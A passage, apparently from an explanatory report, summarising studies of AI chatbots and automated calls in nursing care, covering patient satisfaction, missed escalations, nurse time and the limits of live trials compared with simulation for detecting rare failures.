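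One was a randomised trial at an outpatient reception, with 2,164 patients in the analysis. Half spoke mainly to a chatbot, which called in a nurse when it detected uncertainty in its response, and the other half spoke only to nurses. Patients were more satisfied with the chatbot and nurse together than with nurses alone (3.91 against 3.39), and ratings of factual accuracy and safety did not differ significantly. But the chatbot failed to flag six of the 40 responses that reviewers later identified as uncertain or potentially harmful, a detection rate of 85% (margin of error about 71% to 93%). The safety of the arrangement depends on this rate, because nurses cannot correct responses they do not see. The trial did not measure what happened to patients afterwards or the nurses' total workload.

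The other study covered 1,606 automated telephone calls to prepare patients for medical procedures. A registered nurse reviewed every call. The researchers estimated that nurses spent 8.9 minutes per patient, compared with the 20 minutes nurses said they usually needed. The study had no comparison group working at the same time. The researchers calculated the 8.9 minutes from the times at which nurses signed reports, leaving out gaps of 40 minutes or more, so they may have excluded some time that nurses spent working.

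Across the 28 reports, El Arab and colleagues found no proof of lasting benefit to patients or of less nursing work over a complete episode of care. They also found no study of what happened after an AI made a mistake, including who was held accountable and how the patient could seek redress.

Live testing has its own limits. *Validation is not enough* notes that hospitals often learn the correct diagnosis days or weeks later, so they discover many failures only in retrospect. Rare failures are even harder to detect. Suppose the ward software dangerously misleads a nurse about one patient in 2,000, and the ward admits 30 patients a week. Such a case would occur less than once a year on average, so a six-month trial would probably miss the problem. A simulation can present that patient to 40 nurses in an afternoon. The hospital would still need the live trial to find out whether nurses have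 time to look at the screen, how often the blood pressure readings are late, and whether more patients get help in time.
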